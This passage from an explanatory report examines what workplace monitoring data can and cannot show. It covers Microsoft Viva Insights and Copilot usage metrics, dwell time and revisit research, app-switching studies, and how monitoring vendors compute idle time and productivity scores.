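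The pattern of lines then gives measures for each person. Microsoft defines a strong tie as a colleague who knows many of the person's other colleagues, and a diverse tie as one who knows few of them. If an analyst's contacts are five teammates who all talk to each other and one engineer who talks to none of them, the engineer is the diverse tie and a likely source of new information. An "influence score" measures how well a person is connected to other well-connected people. A standard calculation, eigenvector centrality, makes each person's score proportional to the sum of their contacts' scores, weighted by frequency of contact. An exchange with a well-connected director can therefore add more to a person's score than an exchange with a new starter.

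Microsoft describes a high score as a sign of "greater potential to drive change", but frequent contact is weak evidence of that. An assistant who arranges the executives' meetings may rank well above a specialist whose advice settles the hardest decisions, mostly by phone or in the corridor.

Metadata can reveal more about particular events. If an employee who rarely contacts the personnel department starts writing to it every day, and also writes to a trade union and an outside employment lawyer, the employer can guess that they have a grievance without opening a message. A burst of late-night meetings between the finance director and an investment bank suggests a deal. These guesses could be wrong, since the employee might be organising a training day, but an employer could still act on them. Viva Insights lets administrators suppress data about sensitive domains and hide subject lines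 that contain chosen keywords, but they have to specify the domains and keywords in advance.

### AI meeting transcripts

With a transcript, the record of a meeting includes what people said as well as metadata such as who attended. Speech-recognition software converts the audio into text and usually adds speakers' names and times, and a language model can produce a summary and a list of tasks. This helps colleagues who missed the meeting and people who find it hard to listen and take notes at the same time. But it also preserves passing remarks that everyone would have forgotten and makes them searchable.

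Each stage can introduce mistakes. The software may transcribe a word incorrectly, or credit a comment to the wrong person when several people share one microphone. The summary may then present the mistake as fact, or leave out the tone that showed a remark was a joke. A manager who uses summaries to judge someone's contribution should at least check the recording, if there is one.

Employers with the right tools can search stored transcripts, email and chat during an investigation. The audit log can also record that someone extracted a transcript from Stream, Microsoft's video service.

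Microsoft also counts how people use the summaries. Opening an AI recap in Teams adds the full length of the meeting to "meeting hours recapped", even if the worker looks at it for only ten seconds. Asking Copilot for a summary 15 minutes into a meeting adds 15 minutes to a different measure. Neither figure measures whether the summary was accurate or saved anyone time.

### Measuring staff use of AI

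Viva Insights now concentrates on the use of AI tools. Microsoft's *Viva Insights web app* (2025) announced a version devoted to Copilot and AI agents, with the older analytics of focus and meetings now optional. The measures include prompts submitted, actions completed and days of use in each application. In analysts' results, a zero means that someone with a Copilot licence didn't use it, while an empty value usually means that they have no licence. Analysts can therefore easily pick out people who decline to use Copilot, at least as unnamed rows in the data.

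Access to these figures widened in 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that managers would no longer need a Viva Insights licence to see team views of Copilot use, and that this change would be on by default from the summer. Microsoft also introduced cost reports that let managers with at least five direct reports see how many Copilot credits their teams use. A similar report for GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, was off by default when the report's public preview began in July, according to Microsoft (2026).

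More detailed data goes to a smaller group. Microsoft (2026) scheduled the general release of a data export for September. The export covers six months, with one de-identified row per user per week. Senior leaders and analysts with company-wide access can download it, but managers who can see only their own teams cannot (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft also planned to release a report in November that gives analysts daily figures, typically two to three days old.

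Counts of AI use are easy to misread because someone who struggles with the tool may submit ten prompts to get an answer that someone else gets with one. "Copilot assisted hours" is an estimate, though its name suggests a measured benefit. Microsoft disclosed that a fault had caused the metric to undercount email drafts and summaries from June 2025 to February 2026, so a comparison of teams in those months would have underrated people who used Copilot mainly for email. Copilot use stays in the row-level data even when an employee uses the opt-out for behavioural data.

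## What dwell time and revisits can show

Dwell time is how long a document, page or application stays in the foreground, and a revisit is a return to it after leaving. Both are easy to calculate from an event log but hard to interpret.

### Calculating the two measures

The time someone spends on a document could mean how long its window is in the foreground, how long they type or use the mouse in it, or how long they look at it. A desktop log contains the first two, but measuring the third requires a camera or an eye tracker.

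The table applies the definitions to the invented half-hour log of an analyst preparing a budget, on the assumption that "yes" in the log means there was input throughout the period.

| Item | Visits | Dwell time | Time with input | Revisits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet | 3 (8, 6 and 2 min) | 16 min | 16 min | 2 |
| PDF report | 1 (12 min) | 12 min | 2 min | 0 |
| Chat | 2 (1 min each) | 2 min | 2 min | 1 |
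| Total | 6 | 30 min | 20 min | 3 |

The analyst may not have looked at the report at all, or may have looked at it for more than 12 minutes if it stayed visible on a second screen.

Small choices in the calculation can change which item ranks first. The spreadsheet has the longest total dwell time, but its visits average only 5 minutes 20 seconds, so the report has the longest time per visit. The rule for idle time also affects the result. With a five-minute threshold, a program would count two active minutes for the report if it starts the idle period at the last input, or seven if it waits until the threshold runs out.

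An item with three visits has two revisits, because the first visit is not a return. Researchers call the share of all visits that are revisits the recurrence rate, which here is 3 out of 6, or 50%. The rate depends on what the program treats as one item. If the analyst wrote to two different colleagues, a program that tracks conversations instead of applications would not count the second chat visit as a return, so it would record two revisits instead of three.

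Some programs check the foreground window at intervals instead of recording each change. The logging software in *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (2025), a study of an AI assistant that helps people stay on task, checked every two seconds. If someone switches from a spreadsheet to chat and back between two checks, the log shows one long visit to the spreadsheet instead of two shorter ones.

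### Dwell time as a clue for search engines

Much of the research on what dwell time means comes from people trying to improve search engines. Data on which pages a person found useful can improve search results, but people seldom rate pages. Researchers therefore looked for behaviour, which they call implicit feedback, that could stand in for ratings. Early studies generally found that people kept useful documents on screen longer than useless ones. Most of those studies covered a single activity, such as reading online news or looking for a job.

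Kelly and Belkin (2004), in *Display Time as Implicit Feedback*, tested whether the pattern held when people used the web for whatever they liked. They gave laptops to seven PhD students, each from a different programme, and followed them for 14 weeks. With the students' consent, the program WinWhatWhere Investigator ran invisibly on the laptops and recorded applications, web addresses and every keystroke, much as employee monitoring software does. It calculated display time as the gap between one action and the next, so a coffee break would have counted towards whichever page was open.

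Each week the students listed their current tasks in their own words, from "writing dissertation" to "purchase mandolin". They then assigned up to 150 of the documents they had viewed to these tasks and rated how useful each document was for its task on a seven-point scale. In total they rated more than 4,800 documents.

Display time varied significantly with usefulness for only one of the seven students. It varied significantly between tasks for five of them, but follow-up tests identified only two specific differences. One student spent longer on news than on shopping, and another spent longer on news than on job searching. The students also differed a lot from each other. One consistently kept documents open longer than the others did, regardless of how useful that student found them.

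Kelly and Belkin studied only seven students and did not claim that their results would generalise. The students rated most documents highly, with averages between 4.6 and 6.1 out of 7, which left few useless documents for comparison. Kelly and Belkin could therefore have missed a modest link between time and usefulness. But a modest link wouldn't much help an employer who wanted to judge one person's time on one document.

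The study's laptop program kept crashing, so the researchers tried to fill the gaps with a second log from a proxy server, a machine that passes on the browser's page requests. They had times from both logs for 2,776 documents, and the two sets were essentially unrelated (a correlation of 0.013, where 1 would be perfect agreement). One likely reason is that the proxy recorded only requests for web pages, so it couldn't detect when a student switched to a word processor. Two products that both report "time on page" can therefore give almost entirely different figures.

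### Fitting the threshold to the task

If display time depends on the task, a rule that takes the task into account should work better. White and Kelly (2006), in *A Study on the Effects of Personalization and Task Information*, tested this on 2,741 documents from the same seven students. They sorted the students' tasks into nine groups, such as travel, teaching and academic research, and set aside 412 documents to choose thresholds. A document counted as useful if it was on screen for at least the threshold time.

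The researchers compared four ways of setting the threshold, each based on median display times. The first used a single threshold of 11 seconds for everyone. The second used a threshold for each task group, ranging from 4 seconds for jobs and funding to 29 seconds for teaching. The third used a threshold for each student, ranging from 4 to 49 seconds. The fourth used a threshold for each combination of student and task.

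The researchers then simulated a search engine that learned from the remaining documents. Whenever a document passed the threshold, the program added words from it to the student's search, reran the search and counted how many results the student had rated useful. After 20 such documents, average precision (a standard measure of search accuracy) was 20% higher with task thresholds than with the single threshold. It was 26% lower with personal thresholds and 8% lower with the combined thresholds.

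White and Kelly expected task information to help, but they were surprised that the personal thresholds failed. They suggested that different people doing the same kind of task may behave more alike than one person doing different tasks. The differences were statistically significant from the tenth document onwards, but by the twentieth only 11 to 14 search tasks had enough data to count, so the exact percentages are not very reliable.

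Some software learns each employee's usual pattern of computer activity and flags departures from it. *X-SYNTH* (2026), a design for a workplace AI system that treats computer activity as a record of human attention, supports the idea that software can learn an individual's baseline by citing evidence that work rhythms are structured and predictable. People may well have such baselines, but they will also depart from them when their work changes. If someone who normally answers customer queries spends a week on a tender, software with no record of the tender could report the departure as a change in the worker.

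Later laboratory studies made comparisons easier by giving everyone the same tasks. In *Using dwell time as an implicit measure of usefulness*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2011) asked 32 people to search for information for four tasks and save the pages they found useful. The dwell time that best separated saved pages from the rest differed by type of task. Dwell time alone predicted usefulness acceptably for factual tasks, where people look things up, but poorly for intellectual tasks, where they have to produce ideas or findings of their own, as they do in much professional desk work.

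Knowing more about the person and the stage of the work can make dwell time easier to interpret. Liu and Belkin (2015), in *Personalizing information retrieval for multi‐session tasks*, had 24 people each visit a laboratory three times to work on parts of a larger task. The plan for the experiment, *Personalizing Information Retrieval Using Task Features, Topic Knowledge, and Task Products*, describes the tasks as journalists' assignments, with a short report to write at each session. The three parts were independent in one assignment, while in the other some parts built on others. Liu and Belkin found that some kinds of dwell time were a reliable sign of usefulness when they took the stage of the task into account, but only in certain types of task. Taking account of participants' knowledge of the topic also helped, and mattered more than stage when the researchers had information on both.

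The same plan describes an earlier finding by Kelly and Cool that people spend less time reading as they become more familiar with a topic, while saving a larger share of what they view. An employer who treats long dwell times as a sign of diligence would therefore tend to favour novices over experts.

### Why people return to a page

Studies of web browsing show that returning is normal. *Revisitation Patterns in World Wide Web Navigation* (1996) analysed six weeks of browsing by 23 people and found that 58% of page visits were revisits. About a decade later Obendorf, Weinreich and colleagues (2007), in *Web Page Revisitation Revisited*, followed 25 people for between 52 and 195 days and recorded 137,272 page visits. They showed how much the answer depends on the definition of a page:

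| What counts as the same page | Average share of visits that are revisits |
|---|---|
| Same address, ignoring search terms and other parameters | 69.4% |
| Same full address | 45.6% |
| Same full address and same form entries | 43.7% |
| Same content | 34.6% |

Obendorf and colleagues had first removed events that the user did not cause, such as advertisements loading and pages refreshing themselves. Without this step, the average would have been 54.1%. A monitoring product that does not remove automatic reloads may record dozens of returns to a news page that a worker had only left open in a tab.

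The same browsing could produce different revisit counts depending on whether the software records switches between browser tabs. People who opened search results in new tabs used the back button less, because the list of results stayed open. Switching between tabs sends no new page request, so the researchers' log did not count it as a revisit. Desktop software that records the address of the active tab could count each switch as one.

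People often revisit a page just to navigate. Backtracking was the most common kind of revisit in Herder (2005), *Characterizations of User Web Revisit Behavior*, and people used it to find new information as well as to return to old information. Someone who opens five search results in turn and goes back to the list after each one revisits the list five times without being interested in the list itself.

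People also return to check for changes. *Resonance on the Web* (Adar, Teevan and Dumais, 2009) compared the browsing of 2.3 million users with hourly copies of more than 40,000 pages, and found that revisit patterns were related to the amount and type of change on a page. An office worker who opens a ticket queue every ten minutes may be checking for new tickets, as the job requires.

People also return to look something up again. *Information Re-Retrieval*, which analysed a year of searches by 114 anonymous Yahoo users and separately surveyed 119 volunteers, found that as many as 40% of searches were attempts to find something again. Other returns resume a task, as when the analyst in the half-hour log went back to the spreadsheet twice because the budget was in it.

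The time between visits gives some indication of the reason. Adar, Teevan and Dumais (2008), in *Large Scale Analysis of Web Revisitation Patterns*, analysed five weeks of logs from more than 612,000 users, along with a survey about why people went back, and identified four main patterns. A patent application based on the research, Adar, Teevan and colleagues (2009), *Using Web Revisitation Patterns to Support Web Interaction*, explains the method. For each page, the researchers counted how many returns came after each length of gap, such as under a minute, one to two hours, or one to two weeks. They then divided each count by the average for all pages:

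*normalised count = returns to this page after a given gap ÷ average returns per page after that gap*

A result above 1 means that people return to the page after that gap more than they do to a typical page. Sorting the resulting curves by shape gave 12 clusters, which the researchers put into four groups:

- **Fast**, with most returns within an hour. These included pages that people use as a hub while browsing, shopping and reference sites, and pages that refresh themselves.
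- **Medium**, with returns after an hour to a day, such as popular homepages and communication sites.
- **Slow**, with returns after more than a day, such as sites for weekend activities and software updates.
- **Hybrid**, with both fast and slow returns, including some entertainment and hobby pages.

A count of revisits leaves out when they happened. Four visits to a page within three minutes and four visits on successive Monday mornings both count as three revisits, but the first pattern looks like navigation and the second like a weekly routine.

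These curves describe pages, averaged over everyone who used them. Almost anyone returns quickly to a hub page, so a high revisit count may reflect a website's design more than the user's concentration. The share of revisits also varies between people, from 17% to 61% in Obendorf and colleagues' study. The researchers attributed this mainly to people's tasks, habits, private interests and choice of sites, and found no reliable effect of profession. Tasks differed considerably even between colleagues in the same department.

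### Rival explanations for the same signal

A long dwell or a series of returns can have several causes, and an employer needs different data to check each one.

| Explanation | Long dwell | Repeated returns | Data that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | Reading something useful closely | Consulting a good source again | The worker's rating; whether they used the document |
| Difficulty | Rereading a hard passage | Checking a point they didn't understand | The task; the worker's knowledge of it; colleagues' times on the same document |
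| Interruption | Talking to a colleague with the document open | Coming back after each call or message | Call records; the worker's own account |
| Absence | Leaving the document open during a break | Reopening work after each break | Screen locks; input; the worker's own account |
| Slow software | Waiting for a file or an answer | Checking whether a job has finished | Loading times; records of when the program was busy |

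Difficulty and interest are especially hard to tell apart. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2010), in *Can search systems detect users' task difficulty?*, found that document dwell time and the number of content pages viewed per search helped to detect when someone was working on a difficult task. Researchers have therefore used dwell time as a sign both that a page is useful and that the reader is having trouble. Both can be true at once, since a contract that is difficult to read may also be useful to the lawyer reading it.

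Absence is easier to detect in work that involves constant typing. *Student programming behavior with and without phone notification suppression* (2026) distinguishes elapsed time from time spent mentally engaged with a task, and cites earlier research in which keystrokes gave accurate estimates of engaged time in programming classes. Keystroke data can show brief pauses and longer breaks that students might not remember. The method suits programming exercises, which students do mostly at the keyboard, much better than it suits reading.

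Desk workers spend a growing share of their time waiting for AI agents, which can take seconds or minutes to finish a job. A worwho watches the agent adds dwell time without reading anything, and one who leaves to do something else adds a revisit on returning. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), a study of these short waits, logged how long each one lasted and whether the participant stayed on the agent's tab, and combined the logs with questionnaires and interviews. An employer would need at least the start and end times of each wait before treating the time as reading or distraction, and ordinary foreground-window logs don't contain them.

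Much of this extra information is intrusive to collect, and asking the employee is often the easiest way to find out why a document was open for 40 minutes.

### Adding eye tracking and self-reports

Recent studies have combined activity logs with eye tracking. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to ask AI chatbots questions. Webcam software estimated where they were looking about ten times a second and also logged the mouse's position. After removing participants whose data or written summaries were poor, the researchers had 1,336 tasks from 59 people.

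The mouse followed the eyes closely only when an answer was long enough to need scrolling. On short answers the two were weakly correlated, so a still mouse is weak evidence of whether someone is reading a short document. Some people read steadily to the end, some stopped partway and went back, and some barely read the answer at all, even though everyone had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation. When two answers appeared side by side, people read the left one faster.

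Chang and colleagues then tried to predict which of two answers a person preferred. A model that used only the text was right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%. The signals carry some information, which could be useful to a company that trains models on millions of conversations. But the best model still got more than a third of individual preferences wrong, even though it used eye movements, which most employers don't record.

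Self-reports can supply the worker's purpose, which neither a log nor an eye tracker records. Yu and colleagues logged their 17 participants on 10 to 28 working days each and matched the logs to short check-ins during the day. Nine participants also answered questions later while watching video clips of their own work. The check-ins rely less on memory, while the clips give people a particular episode to explain. In *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention*, people using the assistant stated at the start of each session what they intended to do and rated at the end how well their behaviour had matched it. Half an hour on YouTube can then count as on-task for someone who set out to watch a programming tutorial.

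Workers can also label their tasks as they go. In *Data Collection of Real-Life Knowledge Work in Context* (2024), eight students did this for two months, producing more than 61,000 logged events in 56 labelled contexts. White and Kelly's results suggest that such labels would be the most valuable addition to a dwell-time log. However, the students labelled their tasks for a research dataset, while employees whose pay depends on the labels would have a reason to choose flattering ones.

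### From searchers to employees

The search studies suggest that employees' dwell times will vary with the task, its stage and the worker's knowledge of the subject. An employer who wants to use a threshold should at least fit it to the type of work and check it against an independent measure of that work. The published thresholds won't transfer to the workplace. Eleven seconds, for example, was the median viewing time for web pages that seven students visited in the early 2000s, and is no guide to how long an accountant should spend on a set of accounts.

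The search researchers were also predicting whether a page was useful to its reader, not whether the reader was being productive. A student could give the highest rating to a page about mandolins. For a search engine, a longer dwell is at worst a weak sign of usefulness. For an employer, it isn't clear whether longer is better, because a reviewer who spends an hour on a contract could be more thorough than a colleague who spends 20 minutes, or just slower. The employer would have to check the quality of the review to find out.

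Mistakes can also do more harm in employee appraisals than in web search. If a search engine wrongly counts a page as liked, the user sees some poor results and can ignore them. Search engines can also average over many users, so individual errors partly cancel out. An appraisal concerns one person, who may lose a bonus because they spent an afternoon on a difficult document.

Participants in the search studies gained nothing by keeping a page open. Employees who learn that dwell time affects how they are judged can leave documents on screen while they do something else. If they do, the measure will be less accurate than it was in the research.

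Dwell time and revisits are probably more useful for finding problems with documents and software than for ranking people. If most of a team spends ten minutes on a form that should take two, or keeps going back to the same help page, the form or page may need rewriting. Team totals are enough to spot this, and a few conversations with staff can help find the cause.

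## What app switching can show

App switches are easy to count from event logs, but the count doesn't show what the worker was doing before and after each switch. Without that information, a manager who takes a high count as a sign of distraction may be wrong.

### Windows, applications, tasks and interruptions

A window switch brings another window to the front, which may be a second document in the same program. An app switch is a window switch from one application to another. Neither is necessarily a change of task. People change tasks when they stop working towards one goal and start on another, for example when they leave a budget to write up an expenses claim. An interruption breaks off a task before the person has finished with it. The cause may be external, like a phone call, or internal, like a decision to check the news.

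The half-hour log of the analyst preparing a budget runs: spreadsheet, chat, spreadsheet, PDF report, chat, spreadsheet. That makes six stretches and five app switches:

*switches per hour = 5 ÷ 0.5 hours = 10*

*average stretch = 30 minutes ÷ 6 = 5 minutes*

All five switches could belong to one task. The analyst might have asked a colleague for the March figures, entered them in the spreadsheet, checked them against the report, told the colleague about a discrepancy and then corrected the spreadsheet. If both chats were about lunch, the same switches would include four changes of task, because the analyst left the budget twice and came back twice. People can also change task without switching apps, for example by finishing a budget and starting a sales forecast in the same spreadsheet program.

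### How long people stay on one thing

Some of the best-known evidence comes from Gloria Mark, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, and her colleagues. For *Constant, Constant, Multi-tasking Craziness* (2004), González and Mark studied 14 analysts, developers and managers at a US investment management company. A researcher sat behind each person for three days and noted the time, to the second, whenever that person opened an application, made a call or picked up a document.

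People spent an average of 2 minutes 11 seconds on a device or paper document before moving to something else. González and Mark grouped these events into "working spheres", sets of events that share a goal, such as adding a feature to a piece of software. People stayed in one working sphere for an average of 11 minutes 28 seconds. Ignoring diversions of under two minutes raised the average only to about 12 minutes. The workers said constant switching between events was typical of their day and not always harmful. González and Mark thought switching between working spheres was more likely to cause problems.

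The observers could see the screen, hear conversations and ask questions at the end of the day, but they still couldn't match 16% of events to a working sphere. Software that has only window names and times is likely to do worse.

*No Task Left Behind?* (Mark, Gonzalez and Harris, 2005) extended the research to 24 people by adding a second team at the same company. Stretches in a working sphere averaged 11 minutes 4 seconds, and 57% ended in an interruption. All 24 worked in a fast-moving financial business where mistakes were expensive, so people in calmer offices may switch less.

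### Where the 47 seconds comes from

The claim that people now pay attention to a screen for only 47 seconds comes from Mark's 2023 book *Attention Span*. The blog Joyful Public Speaking (2023) reproduces the passage. Mark reports averages of about 150 seconds on a screen in 2004, 75 seconds in 2012, and 44 to 50 seconds in studies from 2016 to 2021. The 47-second figure summarises those later studies and is the midpoint of their range. In the 2016 study, half of the stretches were shorter than 40 seconds.

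Two of the results came from other researchers who also used computer logs. A dissertation by Mark's student Fatema Akbar reported an average of 44 seconds among 50 office workers over three to four weeks. In *The Work Life of Developers* (2018), Meyer, Barton and colleagues logged 20 software developers at four companies for an average of 11 workdays each. Mark gives the developers' average as 50 seconds.

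The later figures agree well with each other, but the fall from 150 seconds is less certain. In the 2004 study, an observer timed people with a watch and could easily have missed a quick glance at another window that a log would record. The studies also covered different people in different jobs.

The 47-second figure measures how long a person stays on one screen before moving to another, not how long they can concentrate. Someone copying figures from a report into a spreadsheet may switch every 20 seconds for an hour while thinking about nothing else. Mark told Cara Capuano, in an interview for the University of California, that people's attention "flits around from screen to screen". A log can show the movement between screens, but not whether the person's thoughts also moved to a new subject.

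### Where the 1,200 toggles come from

Another popular figure is that workers toggle between applications about 1,200 times a day. It comes from *How Much Time and Energy Do We Waste Toggling Between Applications?*, a Harvard Business Review article by Murty, Dadlani and Das (2022). They analysed up to five weeks of logs from 137 people in 20 teams at three very large companies, about 3,200 days of work in total. Most of the teams did support work such as finance, personnel, recruiting and inventory management.

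The average user switched between applications and websites nearly 1,200 times a day. Over an eight-hour day, that is about once every 24 seconds, roughly twice as often as in Mark's later figures. After 65% of switches, the user switched again in under 11 seconds. Some of the work required this switching. At one consumer goods company, each person involved in a supply-chain transaction switched about 350 times between 22 applications and websites to complete it.

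Murty and colleagues also estimated how much time the toggling took up. They found that people took an average of just over two seconds longer to begin the next step of their work after a switch. At 1,200 switches a day, this added up to just under four hours a week, or 9% of working time.

The count of switches is more reliable than the estimate of time lost. The article gives no baseline for the two seconds, and part of the pause could be useful, because someone who has just opened an invoice needs a moment to read it. Murty founded Soroco, which makes the software used for the measurements, and Das works there. The article recommends that companies invest in this kind of software.

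Later accounts often treat app switches as changes of task. A University of Calgary news item (2026) about research on professionals who move between dissimilar tasks said that workers toggle more than 1,200 times a day and waste up to 9% of their time "on task switching". The original study, by Murty and colleagues, counted moves between applications and websites, many of them within a single transaction. Murty and colleagues contributed to the confusion by writing that a toggle between two applications "equates to context switching". They blamed the switching on badly designed work and too many applications, not on inattentive staff.

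The averages differ greatly depending on what counts as a switch:

| What ends a stretch | Who and how | Average stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Moving to another application or website | 137 support staff, logs | About 24 seconds |
| Moving to another screen | 20 developers, logs | 50 seconds |
| Moving to another device or paper document | 14 finance workers, observer | 2 min 11 s |
| Moving to another working sphere | 24 finance workers, observer | 11 min 4 s |

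A monitoring product that reports "average focus time" could be using any of the first three definitions, or one of its own.

### What interruptions cost

In *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) used logs to follow people through interruptions. Their tracking program collected 2,267 hours of activity over two weeks from the computers of 27 people at their own organisation, including developers, researchers and managers. It recorded windows, some keyboard actions, and every email and instant-message alert.

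People received about four email alerts and three message alerts an hour. If someone opened a program within 15 seconds of an alert from it, Iqbal and Horvitz assumed that the alert had caused the switch. By this rule, people responded at once to 41% of email alerts and 71% of message alerts.

They then spent 8 to 10 minutes on average in email, messages and other programs before going back to any of the applications they had left. They took another 11 to 16 minutes on average to resume the suspended work, and Iqbal and Horvitz defined resuming as spending more than 15 seconds in it. In 27% of cases, people hadn't resumed after two hours.

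These times include useful work, such as answering an urgent email and then dealing with the problem it describes. The study also had no comparison group without alerts, so it can't show how long people would have spent in email anyway. All 14 participants who were interviewed said they habitually broke off to check email whether or not an alert had arrived.

The study does show that people switch more after an interruption. In the five minutes before an alert, they switched 0.84 times a minute. This rose to 1.33 times a minute after they responded immediately to an email alert, and to 2.34 as they tried to get back to their earlier work. A burst of switching can therefore mean that someone is trying to return to a task. Yet even the rate before the alert is about 50 switches an hour, five times the budget analyst's rate.

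Mark, Gonzalez and Harris found that people resumed 77% of interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 25 minutes 26 seconds. This average measures how long people were away from the work, not how long they took to regain concentration. While away, they worked on more than two other things on average. The standard deviation was nearly 55 minutes, so a few very long gaps probably raised the average.

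An employer who looks only at the speed and quality of work can miss the harm that interruptions do. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008), people finished interrupted tasks faster than uninterrupted ones, with no difference in quality. They seemed to compensate for the interruptions by working harder, and they reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort.

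### Switches people choose and switches others impose

In González and Mark's study, people interrupted themselves about as often as something else interrupted them. The balance depends on the job. Mark, Gonzalez and Harris found that 59% of managers' interruptions were external, while analysts and developers had about as many self-interruptions as external ones.

The reasons for stopping vary too. One analyst described leaving a problem alone while still "thinking about it in the background", a sensible way to deal with a hard problem. Many of the other self-interruptions were for personal matters or general organising. People took an average of 29 minutes to return to work they had left by choice, compared with 23 minutes after an external interruption, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

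Switching tasks can be disruptive even when workers choose to do it. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Shakeri Hossein Abad, Noaeen and colleagues (2018) surveyed 141 software developers, who considered task switches, planned or not, about as disruptive as random interruptions. The effect may also depend on the task being interrupted. *Task Interruption in Software Development Projects* (2018) used 4,910 task logs from 17 developers to compare how interruptions affected different types of task, taking account of factors such as the time of day and how far the task had progressed. A count of app switches doesn't show the type of task or its stage.

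Desktop logs are poor at distinguishing switches that workers choose from those imposed on them. An employer could apply Iqbal and Horvitz's 15-second rule, but only if the software records when alerts arrive. Many interruptions don't involve the computer. About two-thirds of the interruptions González and Mark recorded were visits, phone calls, conversations through cubicle walls or people leaving their desks. When a colleague stops by for ten minutes, the worker's spreadsheet stays in the foreground and the log shows an unusually long stretch without a switch.

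### Detecting changes of task

Changes of task matter more than changes of window, so researchers have tried to detect task changes from logs. Meyer, Satterfield and colleagues (2020) collected data from 25 professional developers for *Detecting Developers’ Task Switches and Types*. They observed 12 of them for about four hours each. The other 13 worked as usual for about four days, while a program asked them every hour to mark their task changes on a timeline of the applications they had used.

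The developers had trouble remembering these changes. The researchers discarded 289 of 557 hourly reports because the developers weren't confident enough in their answers. The researchers also excluded one man who had counted every app switch as a change of task.

The developers switched tasks about six times an hour, with individual averages ranging from 1.8 to 18.9. They stayed in one application for an average of 1.6 minutes at a time, which implies about 37 app switches an hour, or roughly six for every task switch.

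A machine-learning model compared activity before and after each app switch, including typing speed, mouse use, type of application and words in window titles. It predicted whether the person had changed task. When trained separately for each developer, the model was right 84% of the time. A program that always predicted "no change" would have been right about as often, because only about one app switch in six was a change of task.

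Precision and recall are more informative. Precision, the share of predicted changes that were real, was 62%. Recall, the share of real changes that the model found, was 35%. In an eight-hour day with 48 real changes of task, such a model would find about 17, miss 31 and report 10 that never happened. That is considerably better than guessing and could be good enough for a tool that helps people reopen the files they were using, but it is much too inaccurate for judging how often an individual changes task.

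An employer that installs such a tool would start without labelled data about its own staff. When Meyer and colleagues tested a model on people it hadn't been trained on, it detected more than half of the real task changes, but fewer than half of its predictions were correct. Both kinds of model could detect only task changes that coincided with an app switch, so they would miss a developer moving from one bug to the next in the same program.

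The researchers also used a model to identify the type of task, and it was right 61% of the time when given the correct start and end times. It recognised 85% of development work but only 24% of planning. It often confused planned meetings, unplanned meetings and personal time, because people tended to be away from the keyboard during all of them.

Results can worsen outside the laboratory. In an earlier study, *An industrial case study of Coman's automated task detection algorithm*, Zou and Godfrey tested a method that had been 80% accurate in a laboratory. When they used it with professional developers in industry, it often split one large task into several. A manager who relied on it would have thought the developers' work was more fragmented than it was.

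### How software adds switches

Some switching happens because of how computers arrange windows. In *The Hidden Cost of Window Management*, Jeuris, Tell and colleagues (2018) recorded people working on four tasks on a Windows 7 laptop. Each task needed two to four windows, and an experimenter told participants when to move to the next task. The analysis covered 44 returns to an earlier task by six people.

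Participants took an average of 25.5 seconds to resume a task. They searched for an already open window an average of about three times per return, so a log could show several window switches for one change of task. Half of the returns included at least one mistake, such as opening the wrong file. One participant repeatedly failed to find a window with a keyboard shortcut and had to use the taskbar instead.

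The study had only six participants and used artificial tasks, so its exact times won't apply to most offices. But the extra switches came from a familiar problem, searching for a document hidden behind other windows. Jeuris and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which people switched windows less when they had room to keep more of them visible. Giving someone a second monitor could therefore lower their switching rate even if their work stays the same.

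### What a manager could check

A manager who sees a high switching rate should first find out what the software counts as a switch. If it counts browser tabs or pop-up windows, the rate may be a poor measure of how someone works. The manager should then compare people who do the same job with similar equipment.

If most employees switch between applications often, the tools are a likely cause. Watching someone complete a transaction will show how many applications it needs and whether staff have to copy the same number from one to another. If they do, connecting the two systems may be the remedy.

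If one person switches apps more than their colleagues, their role may explain it. Someone who answers a team's questions has to open chat whenever one arrives, and switching less could mean slower answers for the team. The manager can check what the job requires and ask colleagues whether they depend on quick replies.

Frequent switching may also mean the person is distracted, but frequent visits to shopping or sports sites, together with late or careless work, would be better evidence of that. Some personal time is normal. The developers in Meyer and colleagues' study spent almost ten minutes of each hour on personal matters, including breaks. If the person is distracted, the manager still needs to ask why, because constant messages from colleagues call for a different response than boredom does.

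A high switching rate is often a normal part of the work, and there is no ideal rate. Jeuris and colleagues cite experiments in which productivity was highest at a moderate level of task switching, while frequent switching reduced accuracy. Some switching helped with easy tasks but could hurt performance on hard ones. A low rate doesn't prove concentration, because someone can watch a film for an hour without switching apps.

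## How activity records become productivity and attention scores

Monitoring products turn logs into scores in broadly similar ways. The software cleans the log, sets aside idle time, labels applications as productive or unproductive, adds up the minutes and compares the total with a target or other totals. The manager then sees a number, a colour or an alert. The arithmetic is simple, and vendors publish much of it in their help pages, which are good evidence of how a product calculates a score but not that the score measures productivity.

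### Cleaning the log

ActivTrak, which sells monitoring software, says it matches each person's activity across devices and removes duplicate records before sorting the rest into categories. Customers can also import approved leave from their personnel system so that time off doesn't count as inactivity.

Calendar data can fill some of the gaps in a desktop log. If the calendar shows an in-person meeting while the computer is inactive, ActivTrak counts the time as work. This helps people who spend much of the day in meeting rooms, but the time still counts if a worker skips the meeting, as it does with meeting hours in Viva Insights.

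### When a pause becomes idle time

Default idle thresholds vary. Apploye uses 5 minutes, and Flowace's *Work Time and Productivity Metrics* gives 10. Intelogos uses 20, but customers can set it from 10 to 60 minutes or switch idle detection off.

Products also differ in what they do with the minutes before the threshold. Teramind's *Are there different ways to understand idle time among employees?* explains that once a pause reaches the threshold, the software reclassifies the whole pause as idle, including the minutes it had counted as active. RescueTime's *What's the difference between a Focus Session and Focus Work?* says that after five minutes without input, the program erases those five minutes from the log. ActivTrak keeps the minutes before the threshold. In an example from its *Glossary*, the software records a 15-minute break as two active minutes, three "passive" minutes and ten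 inactive ones.

Hubstaff lets workers decide whether to keep idle time on their timesheets. Hubstaff's *Idle Time vs. Unproductive Time* gives the example of someone who reads a PDF for 12 minutes without touching the computer. When they move the mouse, the program shows a notice that they have been idle for that long, and they can discard the time or keep it with the label "idle".

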